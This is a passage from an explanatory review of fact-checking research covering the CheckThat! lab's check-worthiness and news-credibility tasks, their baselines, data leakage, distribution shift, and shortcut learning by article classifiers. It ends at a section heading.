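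Teams can also use large language models. They can fine-tune one, as PoliMi-FlatEarthers did with GPT-3 in 2022, or prompt one with a definition of check-worthiness and ask for a yes-or-no answer or a score. Prompting requires few or no labelled examples, and an editor can change the definition by editing the prompt. However, the scores may barely differ between claims, which makes the claims hard to rank.

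### What a random ranking would score

The table gives the best official score in English for each task scored by MAP.

| Test set | Check-worthy items | Prevalence | n-gram baseline | Best official MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates and speeches, 2018 | 192 of 4,882 | 3.9% | 0.120 | 0.133 |
| Debates and speeches, 2019 | 110 of 7,079 | 1.6% | not reported | 0.166 |
| Tweets, 2020 | 60 of 140 | 42.9% | 0.579 | 0.806 |
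| Debates and speeches, 2020 | 136 of 21,514 | 0.6% | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Tweets, 2021 | 19 of 350 (inferred) | 5.4% | 0.052 | 0.224 |
| Debates and speeches, 2021 | 298 of 5,300 | 5.6% | 0.235 | 0.402 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are check-worthy, and it determines the score expected from a random ranking. If 4 per cent of the items in a long list are check-worthy, a random ranking will have a precision of about 0.04 at most ranks, and therefore an average precision of about 0.04. The random ranking that Atanasova and colleagues tried in 2018 scored 0.049, close to the prevalence of 3.9 per cent.

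On short lists a lucky hit near the top lifts the average a little. For N items, R of them check-worthy, the exact expected score of a random order is

H/N + (R − 1)/(N − 1) × (1 − H/N), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This is 0.45 for the 2020 tweets and 0.07 for the 2021 tweets. It is also 0.45 for the ten Aldmere tweets, so the 0.70 in that example is less impressive than it looks.

Scores for debates and speeches can be misleading when compared across years. The best score rose from 0.087 in 2020 to 0.402 in 2021, but the n-gram baseline also rose, from 0.053 to 0.235, although the method had not improved. Check-worthy sentences were about nine times as common in the 2021 test set, after the organisers corrected its labels, as in the 2020 set. There was a real gain within 2021, when a fine-tuned BERTweet beat the baseline by 0.17 on the same sentences. The only other team fine-tuned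 RoBERTa and scored 0.135, well below the baseline.

Dividing each score by its prevalence doesn't make the years comparable either, so the safest comparisons are between systems tested on the same list. The best system for the 2020 debates scored 14 times the prevalence, while the best for the 2020 tweets scored 1.9 times. No system could have exceeded 2.3 times on those tweets, because MAP cannot go above 1.

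### Rarer claims or different tweets?

The score on English tweets fell from 0.806 in 2020 to 0.224 in 2021, although the two tasks shared data. The 2021 teams trained their systems on the 2020 training and development tweets and tuned them on the 2020 test tweets. Only the 350 test tweets were new. If the systems had learned what makes a tweet check-worthy, the score should not have fallen so far.

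The new test set had 19 check-worthy tweets, or 5.4 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the 2020 test set. The overview by Nakov and colleagues doesn't give this number, but it follows from the R-precision scores. R-precision is P@k with k set to R, the number of check-worthy tweets, so every score must be a whole number divided by R. The English scores are 0, 0.053, 0.105, 0.158, 0.211 and 0.263, which are 0/19 to 5/19, so R must be 19 or a multiple of it. If R were 38, the team that scored 0.263 would have found ten check-worthy tweets in its first 38, but it found only eight in its first 50. If R were 57 or more, the n-gram baseline could not have scored zero, because it had a hit at about rank 50.

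Accenture's 2020 results allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall rarity alone explains. The first 50 tweets on its list included 37 of the 60 check-worthy ones, or 62 per cent, and 13 of the 80 others, or 16 per cent. (The organisers label this column P@30, but 0.74 of 30 tweets is not a whole number, while 0.74 of 50 is 37.) At the same rates, a system given 19 check-worthy tweets and 331 others would find about 12 of the 19, along with 54 false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.74 to 0.18 even though the model was as good as before. A rough reconstruction of the whole list on this basis gives an average precision between 0.3 and 0.4.

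The rarity of check-worthy tweets therefore explains most of the fall. The winner's 0.224 is still below that range, but with so few positives, luck affects the score heavily, since a single check-worthy tweet at rank 1 adds 0.05. Luck is less likely to explain Accenture's score of 0.101 in 2021, when it entered again with a similar design.

The n-gram baseline gives the clearest sign that the tweets themselves had changed. In 2020, 14 of its top 20 tweets were check-worthy. If it had ranked the same shares of check-worthy and other tweets at the top in 2021, its top 29 would have included about four check-worthy ones. Instead, the first one appeared at about rank 50, and the baseline's overall score was slightly worse than the average for a random ordering. The words that marked a tweet as check-worthy in the training data no longer did so. This is distribution shift, a difference between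 the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on.

One likely cause is that the tweets date from different stages of the pandemic. The 2020 tweets all came from March 2020, when it was starting. *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Shaar, Hasanain and colleagues, 2021) reports that collection for the new edition ran until February 2021, by which time people were arguing about vaccines. The labelling may also have become stricter. The 2021 instructions excluded claims that a layperson could easily check, such as the statement that China has 24 times more people than Italy, but the 2020 description of the same question has no such exclusion. If annotators applied it only in 2021, models trained on the earlier definition were penalised for applying it.

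Results in other languages help to separate the two effects. The numbers of check-worthy tweets below again come from R-precision, and the random scores from the formula above.

| Tweets, 2021 | Training data | Test data | Check-worthy in test | Random | n-gram | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Politicians' tweets from one month | The same collection | 120 of 1,248 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.537 |
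| Turkish | Events of 2019 | COVID-19 in 2021 | 183 of 1,013 | 0.19 | 0.354 | 0.581 |
| Arabic | Politics and COVID-19, early 2020 | Gulf reconciliation and US Capitol riot, January 2021 | 242 of 600 | 0.41 | 0.428 | 0.658 |
| English | COVID-19, March 2020 | COVID-19, up to February 2021 | 19 of 350 | 0.07 | 0.052 | 0.224 |

Check-worthy tweets were fairly rare in the Spanish data too, but the n-gram model still scored more than four times the random figure. The Spanish training and test tweets came from the same accounts in the same month. For Arabic and English, where the test tweets covered new events or a later period, the n-gram model scored about the same as chance. The best transformers scored well above chance, presumably because they rely less on particular words. Turkish doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since the subject changed completely between training and test and n-grams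 still helped. The four datasets also differ in size and in who labelled them, so the comparison is suggestive rather than controlled.

The 2020 Arabic task is a cleaner test of how systems handle new topics. Its training data covered three topics and its test data twelve others, all labelled by the same procedure. On the new topics, 21 in 30 of the winner's top-ranked tweets were check-worthy. A fine-tuned transformer therefore seems able to handle a change of topic within a few months, when the labelling instructions stay the same.

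### From ranking to yes or no

In 2022 the lab stopped asking for a ranking and instead had systems classify each tweet as check-worthy or not. The official measure was F1 on the check-worthy class. F1 rewards a sensible cutoff but ignores order, so two systems that flag the same tweets get the same score even if one would have ranked the most urgent claim last. The earlier measures suited a newsroom that reads from the top of a list better.

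F1 also depends on prevalence. A system that flags half the items at random has a recall of 0.5 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is p/(p + 0.5). The random baselines in the next table range from 0.14 to 0.63. They come from the 2022 overview by Nakov and colleagues and from CheckThat! Lab's 2023 leaderboard.

| Language | 2022: best F1 | 2022: random | 2023, text only: best F1 | 2023: random |
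|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.628 | 0.347 | 0.809 | 0.625 |
| Bulgarian | 0.617 | 0.434 | – | – |
| Dutch | 0.642 | 0.451 | – | – |
| English | 0.698 | 0.253 | 0.898 | 0.462 |
| Spanish | 0.571 | 0.139 | 0.641 | 0.172 |
| Turkish | 0.801 | 0.496 | – | – |

The Arabic score of 0.809 in 2023 is arguably a weaker result than the Spanish score of 0.571 in 2022, because it is closer to its baseline. In a separate 2023 task on tweets with images, the best system scored 0.712 in English and 0.399 in Arabic. The random baseline for Arabic was 0.299.

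In 2022, the team NUS-IDS trained one model, mT5, on several languages together and came first in Arabic, Bulgarian, Dutch and Spanish, but eighth in English. PoliMi-FlatEarthers fine-tuned GPT-3 on English alone and came third in English with a score of 0.626, but the same model scored below the random baseline in Arabic and Bulgarian. Labelled examples in languages other than English evidently helped, even for a model that could already process those languages.

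That year also had a separate task of spotting verifiable claims. Annotators had found this easy, but in Arabic only one of three teams beat the baseline, with an accuracy below 0.60.

*The CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, 2024) kept F1 on the check-worthy class as its measure and offered the task in Arabic, Dutch, English and Spanish. The English training data were essentially ClaimBuster's debate sentences, with labels from its coders rather than from newsrooms' choices. English scores from 2024 and those from 2018 to 2021 are based on different definitions of check-worthiness and different measures.

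### A larger dataset: *MultiCW*

The lab's programme no longer includes check-worthiness, so the most recent results come from individual research teams. The largest test is *MultiCW*, with 123,722 texts in 16 languages. Half are informal, such as social media posts, and half are formal. The researchers balanced the collection so that about half the texts in each language and style are check-worthy. They fine-tuned three models on 70 per cent of the texts, repeating the training three times with different random starting points. They then compared these models with 15 large language models that were given instructions but no examples.

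| Model | All texts | Informal | Formal | Four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.923 | 0.875 | 0.972 | 0.866 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.918 | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.813 |
| LESA, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, best of the prompted models | 0.79 | – | – | – |

The figures are accuracies, so guessing would score about 0.50. mDeBERTa and XLM-R are transformers pre-trained on many languages, and LESA is an older design that adds hand-built grammatical features. The results appear excellent, and much better than any in the CheckThat! tables.

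The results are less convincing because of how the researchers filled gaps in the data. Their sources had no formal texts labelled "not check-worthy", so they took sentences from Wikipedia and gave them all that label, reasoning that Wikipedia is common knowledge. The check-worthy formal texts came from fact-checking material. A model could therefore reach 97 per cent by learning to distinguish encyclopedia text from fact-checks, without learning which claims matter to the public.

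The sources also had no informal negatives for 11 of the 16 languages, so the researchers used machine translations from English. The fine-tuned models were 96 to 98 per cent accurate in Portuguese, French and German, which are among the 11, but 80 to 81 per cent accurate in Arabic, which had plenty of original negatives. The researchers suggest that accuracy differs because languages express claims differently. Another explanation is that the models learned to recognise translated text, in which case the Arabic figure is more realistic.

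The same flaw affects the comparison with large language models, which saw no training examples and so could not pick up such cues. Their prompts also defined the task differently from the labels. The longer prompt told a model to answer yes if a text contained any claim that a fact-checker could verify. Most Wikipedia sentences do, so a model that followed the instruction would have misclassified them. The shorter prompt required a claim to be potentially harmful, although the labels didn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.59 with the shorter prompt and 0.75 with the longer one, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.73 with the shorter prompt and 0.65 with the longer one. These models are now several generations old. The experiment gives little reason to think that fine-tuned models are inherently better at judging check-worthiness.

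The test on new languages is more informative. The researchers held out 27,761 texts in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch, languages in which the models had no check-worthiness training. mDeBERTa lost about six points overall and four or five on informal texts, while XLM-R lost 14 points on informal texts. So a model trained on many languages can apply much of what it has learned to a new one, and the choice of model matters more here than the nearly equal scores on familiar languages suggest. Health, mostly COVID-19, and politics dominate both sets in similar proportions, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the models would handle a new subject.

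### Correcting a small model with labelled neighbours

Fact-checkers change their minds about what is worth checking, and retraining a model each time is inconvenient. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* tests a cheaper approach. Two of its three authors work for Factiverse, a company that sells automated fact-checking, and their problem was that running a large language model on every incoming claim cost too much.

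Their method leaves the model alone and corrects its scores. A small language model first gives a sentence a score c between 0 and 1. The software then looks up the k most similar sentences in a labelled collection, where Y is 1 for check-worthy and 0 for not, and measures how far off the model was on each. The corrected score is

θ = c + average of (Y − c) over the k neighbours.

Suppose the model gives a sentence a score of 0.8. Its three nearest neighbours scored 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, but only the second is labelled check-worthy. The errors (label minus score) are −0.7, +0.1 and −0.8, which average −0.47, so the corrected score is 0.33. With a cutoff at 0.5, the system no longer flags the sentence.

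The formula is equivalent to the neighbours' average label plus the difference between this sentence's score and the neighbours' average score. If a model gives every sentence nearly the same score, that difference is near zero and the result is roughly the neighbours' average label.

The tests used ClaimBuster's 2016 debates, with sentences from 2012 as neighbours, and English data from CheckThat! 2024. The main measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to class size.

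| Model | ClaimBuster: before | ClaimBuster: after | CheckThat! 2024: before | CheckThat! 2024: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.114 | 0.721 | 0.179 | 0.822 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.568 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.899 |

These results use ten neighbours. The gain for Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, comes mostly from the neighbours. Before correction it labelled practically every sentence check-worthy, and averaging the neighbours' labels without a language model scores 0.703 and 0.809. Gemma 3 4B is better evidence for the method. Before correction it found 90 per cent of the check-worthy debate sentences, but it flagged 66 per cent of all sentences when about 26 per cent were check-worthy. The correction reduced this over-flagging,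 and the result beat label averaging by about 0.05 on the debates.

The researchers write that calibration puts small models on a par with large ones, which is nearly true on the CheckThat! data but not on the debates. The corrected Gemma 3 4B scores 0.827 on CheckThat!, against 0.835 for GPT-5.2 without correction, but on the debates the scores are 0.760 and 0.843. Weighted F1 also makes all the models look better at finding check-worthy sentences than they are, because most sentences are not check-worthy and those are easier to classify. On the check-worthy debate sentences alone, calibration raises Gemma 3 4B's F1 from 0.52 to about 0.57 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.63 to about 0.72.

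Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than any model entered in the lab's competitions, yet it disagreed with the coders fairly often until the software showed it, in effect, how they had labelled similar sentences. Its remaining errors probably come less from misunderstanding English than from not knowing how these particular coders decided borderline cases. If so, better models alone won't eliminate the disagreement, and a newsroom would benefit from keeping a record of its own past decisions.

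The method also gives each score a 95 per cent confidence interval, but these intervals are much too narrow. On the debates, they contained the true label 65 per cent of the time with three neighbours and 47 per cent with ten. The researchers advise treating the intervals as a rough guide to which scores are less certain.

New topics are the weak point, since the correction depends on finding similar sentences that are already labelled. In 2016 Donald Trump said "I have no loans from Russia", which the coders considered check-worthy. Gemma 3 4B gave the sentence 0.30, and in a run with three neighbours the correction lowered the score to −0.33. Debates from 2012 can't have contained many similar sentences. An editor could add labelled examples as a new subject emerges, without retraining anything, but the researchers have left that experiment for later.

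## Classifying news articles as true or false

Software that ranks claims by check-worthiness leaves the verdict to a fact-checker. In 2021 the CheckThat! lab began asking teams to predict the verdict too, for whole news articles, in a task it called fake-news detection. Sorting articles this way is generally called credibility classification. Teams received an article's title and text and assigned its main claim to one of four classes. The lab repeated the task in 2022 with an added German test set and has not run it since.

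The dataset's web page, *CT-FAN-21 corpus* (2021), defines the classes roughly as follows:

- **True:** the primary elements of the main claim are demonstrably true.
- **Partially false:** the main claim mixes true and false information.
- **False:** the main claim is untrue.
- **Other:** there is too little evidence to choose one of the other classes, as with disputed or unproven stories.

Nakov and colleagues gave teams no link, author, date or place of publication for the articles, so a system could not look up the publisher or work out which year a phrase like "next Tuesday" referred to.

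### Claims, articles and outlets

Researchers have tried to judge the factuality of single claims, whole articles and the outlets that publish them, and the three judgements can conflict. Suppose the *Aldmere Gazette*, a local paper that rarely makes mistakes, runs a long article on the council's budget under the headline "Half of town's libraries closed". The council closed four of twelve, so the headline claim is false, but every other figure and quotation in the article is right. Meanwhile, a website that invents most of its stories copies the council's press release about the closures. That article and its claim about the closures are accurate, even though the website is unreliable.

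Each CheckThat! article label is a rating of a claim in the article. A fact-checker rated the claim, and the organisers found the article it appeared in and gave the article the same rating. The *Gazette*'s article would therefore count as false. The task definition refers to the article's main claim, but *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab* (Köhler, Shahi and colleagues, 2022) describes no step for confirming that the fact-checker rated that claim. Fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful or important, and those may appear in the ninth paragraph.

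Reported speech is even harder to classify. If the *Gazette* accurately reports that a councillor said half the libraries had closed, but they had not, the article is accurate and the claim inside it is false, and a four-class label cannot record both.

### How an article gets its label

For the 2022 data, the organisers worked in five steps:

1. A program collected reports from fact-checking websites, along with each site's rating and links to the possible source of the claim.
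2. A filter removed links to social media posts, videos and other material that was not a text document.
3. Many reports did not mark the source in a standard way. The organisers took the first three links in each report, because one of them usually led to the source, and checked them by hand. They went through about 1,100 links from 780 English reports and 1,300 links from 650 German ones.
4. Another program extracted the title and paragraphs of each article. People looked again at any article with a missing title or fewer than 500 characters of text, and often found a paywall or a deleted page.
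5. The organisers converted each site's own rating into one of the four classes.

The fourth step began with 711 English and 779 German articles. After the organisers had removed failures and duplicates, 612 and 586 remained.

The conversion in the fifth step loses the most information. These are some of the ratings that went into each class:

| Class | Fact-checkers' ratings |
|---|---|
| True | true, correct, accurate |
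| Partially false | mostly true, half true, barely true, imprecise, misleading, miscaptioned |
| False | false, fake, incorrect, inaccurate, "pants on fire" |
| Other | debated, unclear, unknown, unsupported |

The "partially false" class includes articles rated "mostly true" and articles rated "misleading", although these ratings describe different faults. An article that correctly reports the four library closures but dates them to March instead of April might be rated "mostly true". An article headed "Aldmere shuts a third of its libraries" could be misleading without containing a false sentence, if it left out that two of the four had closed for repairs. A platform might reasonably ignore the first article and put a warning on the second. A classifier trained on these labels can't learn to distinguish the two faults, because the organisers released only the merged classes.

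*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) uses a different cutoff. It puts 45 datasets on a common scale and counts "mostly true" as true and "mostly false" as false. An article that a fact-checker rates "mostly true" can therefore be labelled partially false in one dataset and true in another.

The "other" class also has problems. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) say it is not well defined, because it shows only that an entry has not been verified, and recommend leaving it out. An unproven story may also be confirmed later, which would change the article's correct label even if its text stayed the same.

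The official score, macro-F1, ignores the natural order of three of the classes, which run from true to partially false to false. It therefore penalizes mistaking a true article for a false one no more than mistaking it for a partially false one.

### True articles that nobody had checked

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that somebody doubts, which leaves few true articles to collect. Only 142 of the 900 training articles were true. For the 2022 data, the organisers found more by taking articles that fact-checkers had cited as evidence. Köhler and colleagues reasoned that the fact-checkers had implicitly judged these sources reliable. They also wanted true articles on the same topics as the false ones. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising the topic alone, for example if every vaccine story in the dataset were false and every football story were true.

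However, nobody had rated the added articles, and a fact-checker who cites a newspaper report for one figure has not vouched for its main claim. Adding them also ties the label to the kind of publisher, because many true articles come from publishers that fact-checkers trust, while false ones come from whoever ran a dubious story. This can make the task easy. A reader could guess the labels of the two sample articles in the overview without knowing anything about Quebec or German politics. The true one is a *Montreal Gazette* report that Quebec's liquor and cannabis stores would require proof of vaccination from 18 January. The false one is a German article, with an exclamation mark in its headline, about a secret plan to make Saskia Esken chancellor instead of Olaf Scholz.

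A model trained on such articles could do well by learning how trusted publishers write, which is closer to rating outlets than to checking claims. In the 2022 competition, though, the added articles probably made the task harder. The training and development sets came from the 2021 data, so the organisers' new articles appeared only in the test set. Systems had learned to recognise true articles from examples that somebody had doubted enough to check, and then had to recognise ordinary reports that nobody had questioned as true.

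### The winning score in 2021

The 2021 edition had 900 training articles and 354 test articles, from 11 fact-checking sites. Twenty-five teams made it into the ranking. These are the F1 scores of the top four:

| Team, 2021 | True | Partially false | False | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoFake | 0.824 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.785 | 0.838 |
| Saud | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.514 |
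| DLRG | 0.250 | 0.519 | 0.588 | 0.656 | 0.503 |
| NLP&IR@UNED | 0.247 | 0.536 | 0.629 | 0.459 | 0.468 |

The top three teams submitted after the deadline but before the organisers released the results, so the best on-time score was 0.468. The median was 0.358.

NoFake classified 302 of the 354 articles correctly, compared with 190 for the runner-up. On true articles, NoFake scored 0.824, while no other team scored above 0.442. The model doesn't explain this gap, because *NoFake at CheckThat! 2021* (Kumari, 2021) describes a fine-tuned BERT transformer, and many lower-ranked teams also used BERT or a related model.

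However, Kumari used unusual training data: 206,432 fact-checked items that Kumari's program had downloaded from fact-checking websites, including PolitiFact and Snopes. The program stored each item's title, text, date, site name and class. The rules allowed extra training data, and the organisers had promised not to take test articles from other datasets. That promise protects against overlap with existing collections, but not with a new crawl of fact-checking websites, because the organisers had built the test set from such websites themselves, including PolitiFact. The crawl could easily have picked up a fact-checker's report on a test article, including the verdict.

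Kumari's paper mentions no check for overlap between the extra data and the test articles, so overlap remains possible, though nobody has demonstrated it. The paper also gives no score for the same model without the extra data, which would have shown how much of the result depended on them. The description of the training doesn't resolve the question, since it gives two different learning rates and refers to models for "videos" and "comments", neither of which the task included.

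Removing the test articles from the crawl might not have been enough. Kumari observes that different sites check the same claims and that old claims come back as new stories. A model trained on 206,432 items may well have seen verdicts on many of the test claims without seeing the test articles. If so, the system had at best learned to recognise claims that fact-checkers had already checked. That would help with the pipeline's search for earlier fact-checks, but not with a new story.

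The 2022 results offer little support for the high score of 0.838 in 2021. About half of the 2022 participants trained on additional data, and none came close to that score on the new English articles. A team called NoFake entered only the German task in 2022 and came seventh of eight, with exactly the scores a system would get by labelling every article false, but this is little evidence about the 2021 English system. Until somebody repeats the 2021 result with the overlap removed, 0.514 is the better guide to what the 2021 systems could do.

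### Lower scores in 2022

In 2022 the team iCompass had the best English score, 0.339. It ran one BERT model on the title and another on the text, then combined the two. The organisers' baseline, a single BERT model fine-tuned on the 900 training articles, scored 0.312. Only four of the 25 teams beat the baseline, and the median score was 0.271.

The mix of classes had changed a great deal:

| Data | Articles | True | Partially false | False | Other |
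|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both years | 900 | 16% | 24% | 52% | 8% |
| English test, 2021 | 354 | 18% | 39% | 31% | 11% |
| English test, 2022 | 612 | 34% | 9% | 51% | 5% |
| German test, 2022 | 586 | 41% | 17% | 33% | 9% |

Teams in 2022 used the 2021 test articles as their development set, on which they could compare models and choose settings. (Köhler and colleagues count 364 of these articles, ten more than in the 2021 overview.) Partially false articles were the largest class in this set but made up less than a tenth of the 2022 test set, so systems tuned on the 2021 articles were tuned for a different mix of classes.

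As a baseline, the last row of the next table gives the F1 score that a system would get for each class by putting every article in that class.

| English, 2022 | True | Partially false | False | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCompass | 0.383 | 0.173 | 0.721 | 0.080 | 0.339 |
| NLP&IR@UNED | 0.446 | 0.097 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 0.332 |
| BERT baseline | 0.244 | 0.157 | 0.701 | 0.144 | 0.312 |
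| Every article in that class | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.680 | 0.096 | – |

No team's F1 score for true articles reached 0.511. The comparison is a little harsh, because a system that assigns a class only when it is confident can be useful despite a low F1. But accuracy gives a similar impression. iCompass classified 335 of the 612 articles correctly, while labelling them all false would have got 315 right.

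NLP&IR@UNED took part in both years, though with different systems, so its scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall since 2021 comes from the new class mix. If its precision and recall for each class were equal in 2021 and its error rates had stayed the same, the 2022 mix would have lowered its F1 from 0.536 to about 0.24 for partially false articles and from 0.459 to about 0.33 for "other". It actually scored 0.097 and 0.057. On this estimate, the new mix accounts for about two-thirds of the drop for partially false articles but less than a third of the drop for "other", so the articles themselves had probably become harder for these systems.

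The baseline's scores also suggest that the 2022 test articles differed from the 2021 training articles. The baseline scored 0.42 on the tenth of the training articles that the organisers had held back, and 0.312 on the test set. Köhler and colleagues blame overfitting, which means that a model has learned the peculiarities of its training examples, but overfitting should have lowered the score on the held-back articles too. However, only 90 articles were held back, which is too few to settle the question.

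Teams classifying German articles had only English ones to train on. The winner, ur-iw-hnt, translated the test articles into English with Google Translate, shortened them by picking out important sentences and classified them with a large BERT model. It scored 0.290 and was the only one of eight teams to beat the baseline's 0.242. The abstract by Köhler and colleagues gives 0.242 as the best German score, but the results table lists it as the baseline's. The winner classified 250 of the 586 articles correctly, seven more than if it had called them all true.

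### Can text settle the question?

Having only 900 articles to learn from may contribute to such scores, but it is probably not the main reason for them. Kovachevich (2021), in *Nkovachevich at CheckThat! 2021*, partly blames the small dataset for an average result. But in a second 2021 task, teams had only 318 training examples for sorting some of the same articles into six topics, such as health, crime and elections. Kovachevich scored 0.841 on topics and 0.358 on truth. The best team on topics, NITK_NLP, scored 0.881 and 0.449.

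A system can identify an article's topic from its vocabulary, but it usually can't tell from the text alone whether the article is true. Suppose two reports on the Aldmere budget are identical except that one says the council closed four libraries and the other says six. A system that sees only the text has no basis for choosing between them unless it already knows how many libraries closed. Some articles can be identified as false because they contradict themselves or assert something that everybody knows to be wrong, but most news that fact-checkers look into does neither.

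NaCTeM, a British text-mining centre, designed its *MC-Fake dataset* for methods that detect fake news by looking at how stories spread among users. It argues that fake news is often impossible to spot from its content because the writers mean to mislead.

Large language models complicate the argument because they contain factual knowledge. Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on the 2022 articles without training examples or web search. They prompted it to rate the truthfulness of each text from 0 to 100 and divided the scale into equal thirds for false, partially false and true. It scored 0.428 in English and 0.387 in German, well above the competition winners, even though the researchers counted every "other" article as an error. Without those articles, the English score rose to 0.586.

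A text-only classifier can do better if it has relevant knowledge from training. That knowledge is a kind of evidence, but it has a cutoff date and no cited source. It could also have included the answers, because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and the articles date from 2010 to 2022, so many of the fact-checks that the labels came from could have been in that data. Pelrine and colleagues guarded against this in a separate dataset of 1,957 short claims, taken from PolitiFact articles published after the cutoff, but not for the CheckThat! articles. Current models have far more knowledge than GPT-4 did, which should raise the scores and worsen the leakage.

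The PolitiFact results also show how much evidence can help. One version of GPT-4 scored 0.605 when it saw only the claim, and 0.787 when it also saw PolitiFact's article with the final verdict removed. A later version scored 0.906 when given the same articles. This is a best case, as the researchers say, because such an article doesn't exist until somebody has fact-checked the claim. Even with the verdict removed, the article still contains the reasoning behind it.

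Web search helps much less reliably. When Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 on a range of claim datasets with and without search, search raised the F1 score on PolitiFact claims from 0.636 to 0.697 but lowered it on a set of COVID-19 claims from 0.854 to 0.788. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) concludes, consistent with both results, that even models that can reason and search the web need context selected for them.

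Whole articles have an advantage over single claims. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts and a language model whether the entries in 29 claim datasets gave enough information to judge. All nine agreed that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess without looking something up. Datasets of longer texts did better, since an article usually names the senator whom a one-line claim calls "the senator". The CheckThat! articles passed the test, which means that no more than a quarter seemed impossible to assess. However, only the language model assessed the longer texts, and the pass mark allows for web search. Passing therefore means that someone with a browser could probably check most of these articles, not that a system could judge them from the text alone. The researchers also flagged the dataset because a few dozen common words predicted its labels too well.

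Pelrine and colleagues had people mark which of the PolitiFact claims were clear enough to judge and which were impossible to judge, such as a statement that depends on knowing who "they" are. GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.737 on the clear claims to 0.585 on the impossible ones. A RoBERTa model trained on older PolitiFact claims did the reverse, rising from 0.573 to 0.715. The RoBERTa model can hardly have been assessing truth if it did better on claims that could not be judged, which is a concern for anyone who trains a classifier on text alone.

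### Why run the task at all?

In explaining the task's design, the organisers, Köhler and colleagues, argue that false information in news articles is a particular threat because readers may be less suspicious of an article than of a social media post. They also point out that most earlier research sorted news into just two classes, while fact-checkers' verdicts are rarely so simple, and that labels based on expert fact-checks are costly to obtain. They distinguish systems that compare claims with a store of knowledge from systems that learn from examples to tell true texts from false ones, and say that the task was meant to evaluate the second kind. The low scores of 2022 are a useful finding about how well such systems work. The organisers themselves wrote that the scores were not good enough for satisfactory classification.

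The rules also allowed teams to use outside evidence. In 2021, NLP&IR@UNED searched the web for each article's title and used the reputation of the sites it found, earning the best score among entries submitted on time. In 2022, the team BUM retrieved matching passages from Wikipedia and used a model to classify whether they supported the claim. It came tenth with a score of 0.276. Wikipedia seems a poor source for recent news, so this result is a weak test of whether evidence helps in general.

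Both overviews present the technology as help for human fact-checkers. A classifier that flags articles similar to those their colleagues have rated false could be somewhat useful to them, provided everyone understood that the flag means only that the articles are similar. But the task's scoring doesn't fit this use very well, because it rewards putting each article in a single class, such as "partially false" or "other", instead of ranking the articles. The topic classifier looks more practical, since it was usually right and could send a health story to the health specialist.

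### From articles to outlets

In 2023 the lab turned to publishers. In one task, systems classified articles and whole outlets as left, centre or right, and in another they rated an outlet's factual reporting as low, mixed or high quality. Political bias is separate from truth, since a partisan paper can get its facts right. Outlet factuality is closer to the earlier task and in some ways easier to define, because the evidence is a publisher's record over many stories and one judgement covers thousands of articles. A warning about the website that invents its news would help a reader in Aldmere, but the rating would still be wrong about the press release that the website copied correctly and about the *Gazette*'s headline on the libraries.

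## What article classifiers learn instead of falsity

A classifier can do well on a dataset of true and false news without learning anything about truth. It only needs a feature that correlates with the label in that dataset, even if the two have little to do with each other elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In news, the usual shortcuts are the outlet, topic, period and writing style. A model that uses them is working as trained, because training rewards correct labels however the model reaches them. If a photo credit predicts the label as well as evidence such as a council's accounts would, training gives the model no incentive to use the evidence.

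### Two websites and a perfect score

Suppose someone collects 1,000 articles about Aldmere. Half are true and come from ten local papers, 50 from each. The other half are false and come from two websites, 250 from each. The first website starts every headline with "BREAKING", and the second ends every article with a photo credit. The papers do neither.

A researcher shuffles the articles, trains a model on 800 and tests it on the other 200. About 200 articles from each website are in the training set and about 50 are in the test set. The model can learn to label an article false if the headline starts with "BREAKING" or the text ends with a photo credit, and it will label all 200 test articles correctly. On later articles, though, it will make the same mistakes as an outlet rating, such as labeling the copied press release false.

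Now the researcher splits the data by outlet, training the model on the first website and five of the papers and testing it on the second website and the other five. In the training data, "BREAKING" was a perfect sign of falsity. The second website never uses it, so the model labels all 500 test articles true, missing every false one. Its accuracy is 50 per cent.

Splitting the data by outlet doesn't always expose the shortcut. If one person runs a website in the training set and another in the test set from the same template, the photo credit appears on both, so the shortcut still works.

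Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes the general condition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let y be an article's label and s the signature its publisher leaves on it, such as formatting and house style. A test score overstates what a model can do when

I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) where people will use the model.

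In the Aldmere dataset, an article's outlet fully determines its label, so it provides 1 bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no label. Collecting more articles from the same outlets, or training a bigger model on them, would not help, because a classifier could still predict the label by recognizing the outlet.

### Keeping outlets apart

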